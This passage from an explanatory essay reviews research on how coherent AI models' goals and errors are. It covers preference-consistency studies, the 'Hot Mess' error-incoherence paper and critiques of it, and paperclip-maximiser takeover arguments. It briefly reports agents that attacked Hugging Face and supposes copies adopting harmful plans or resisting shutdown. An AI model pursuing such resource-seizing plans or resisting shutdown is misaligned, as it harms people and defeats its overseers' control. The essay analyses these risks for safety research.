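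Consistency also depends on the type of question. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate amounts of money instead of picking A or B. If a person would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a mug, they should be willing to pay about $10 to exchange the mug for the lamp. No single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' estimates. The questions were about what a person would want, so the result is only indirect evidence about the models' own values, but it shows that a model can rank options consistently without giving consistent amounts. A maximiser needs consistent amounts as well as consistent rankings to choose between gambles.

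### Do larger models fail more randomly?

Hägele and colleagues looked at mistakes instead of preferences. If a model keeps making the same mistake, it may be pursuing the wrong objective. If it makes a different mistake each time, it probably isn't pursuing anything consistently. They separate the two with a formula from statistics,

Error = Bias² + Variance,

and define error-incoherence as Variance / Error. A score of 0 means that every mistake is systematic, and a score of 1 means that the mistakes are all inconsistent.

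They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. Mistakes became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer tasks tend to be harder, so they also compared attempts at the same question. Mistakes were again less consistent in the longer attempts, although these were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

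Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models' mistakes were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

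Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like a machine steadily pursuing a bad goal. In their summary, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. Invented numbers for two models show the problem:

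| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Stronger model | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 90% |

The stronger model makes slightly fewer random errors and almost no systematic ones, so it is more reliable in every way, yet its incoherence score is nine times higher. A broken model that always gives the same answer would score 0. RobertM also points out that in another family, Gemma 3, mistakes became more consistent as the models grew on four of the five groups of questions. RobertM adds that a small network that fails to reach a target through lack of skill isn't pursuing a different target.

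One of the researchers replied that calling the measure "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. The revised summary describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

The finding about longer reasoning has held up better, but its explanation is disputed. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* suggests that the cause may be the questions rather than the model, because a short chain of plausible reasoning might support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one could support almost any of them. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

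The experiments also left out the case that matters most for the paperclip argument, in which the training objective is wrong. They needed tasks with a known right answer, and the researchers believe the training objectives for those tasks were roughly what people intended. Where an objective is wrong, they worry that Bias(spec) would come to dominate as models improve, because better models would have less variance and would follow the objective more closely, including its mistakes. The models tested also date from mid-2025. The agents that attacked Hugging Face a year later kept a project going for days, so a long task no longer guarantees that a system will lose track of what it is doing.

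### Would many goals, or muddled ones, be safer?

The evidence so far favours complex and partly inconsistent values over a single simple goal, but that doesn't make a capable system safe. A machine whose goal was to make many kinds of office supplies would use the same steel as one whose goal was to make only paperclips. In the discussion of Ngo's argument, one participant put the chance that an uncontrolled superintelligence would spend most of its resources on tiny, simple objects at about one in four, but said the estimate could be off by a factor of ten or more. The participant added that the answer mattered very little, because it would be no better if the superintelligence made giant mechanical clocks instead.

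A machine with several values can also behave much as if it had only the one that takes the most resources to satisfy. Suppose its goals are a tidy workshop, regular conversation with its operators and as many paperclips as possible. It can satisfy the first two with one building and a few people, and everything left over goes into paperclips. The operators would be better off than under a pure paperclip maximiser, because the machine needs them for conversation, but nobody else would. Extra values protect people only if some of them are about people and carry enough weight when they conflict with the rest.

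Inconsistency offers more protection, because a system that keeps changing direction is bad at long plans. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers behind the Hot Mess experiments, suggested in 2023 that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction that it applies coherently. By that rule, greater capability can make up for lower coherence. A system with a capability of 100 that applies half of it coherently has an effective capability of 50, while one with a capability of 1,000 that applies only a tenth has an effective capability of 100. Similarly, humans may well be less single-minded than worms, but they are more dangerous to other animals.

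Random failures are easier to correct than deliberate ones, since an AI that neglects a reactor because it is distracted by poetry has no reason to stop anyone from shutting the reactor down. But developers run many copies of the same system. If each run had an independent 1% chance of adopting a harmful plan and pursuing it competently, the chance that at least one of 1,000 runs would do so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. The copies could still behave excellently on average, and their failures would count mostly as variance rather than bias.
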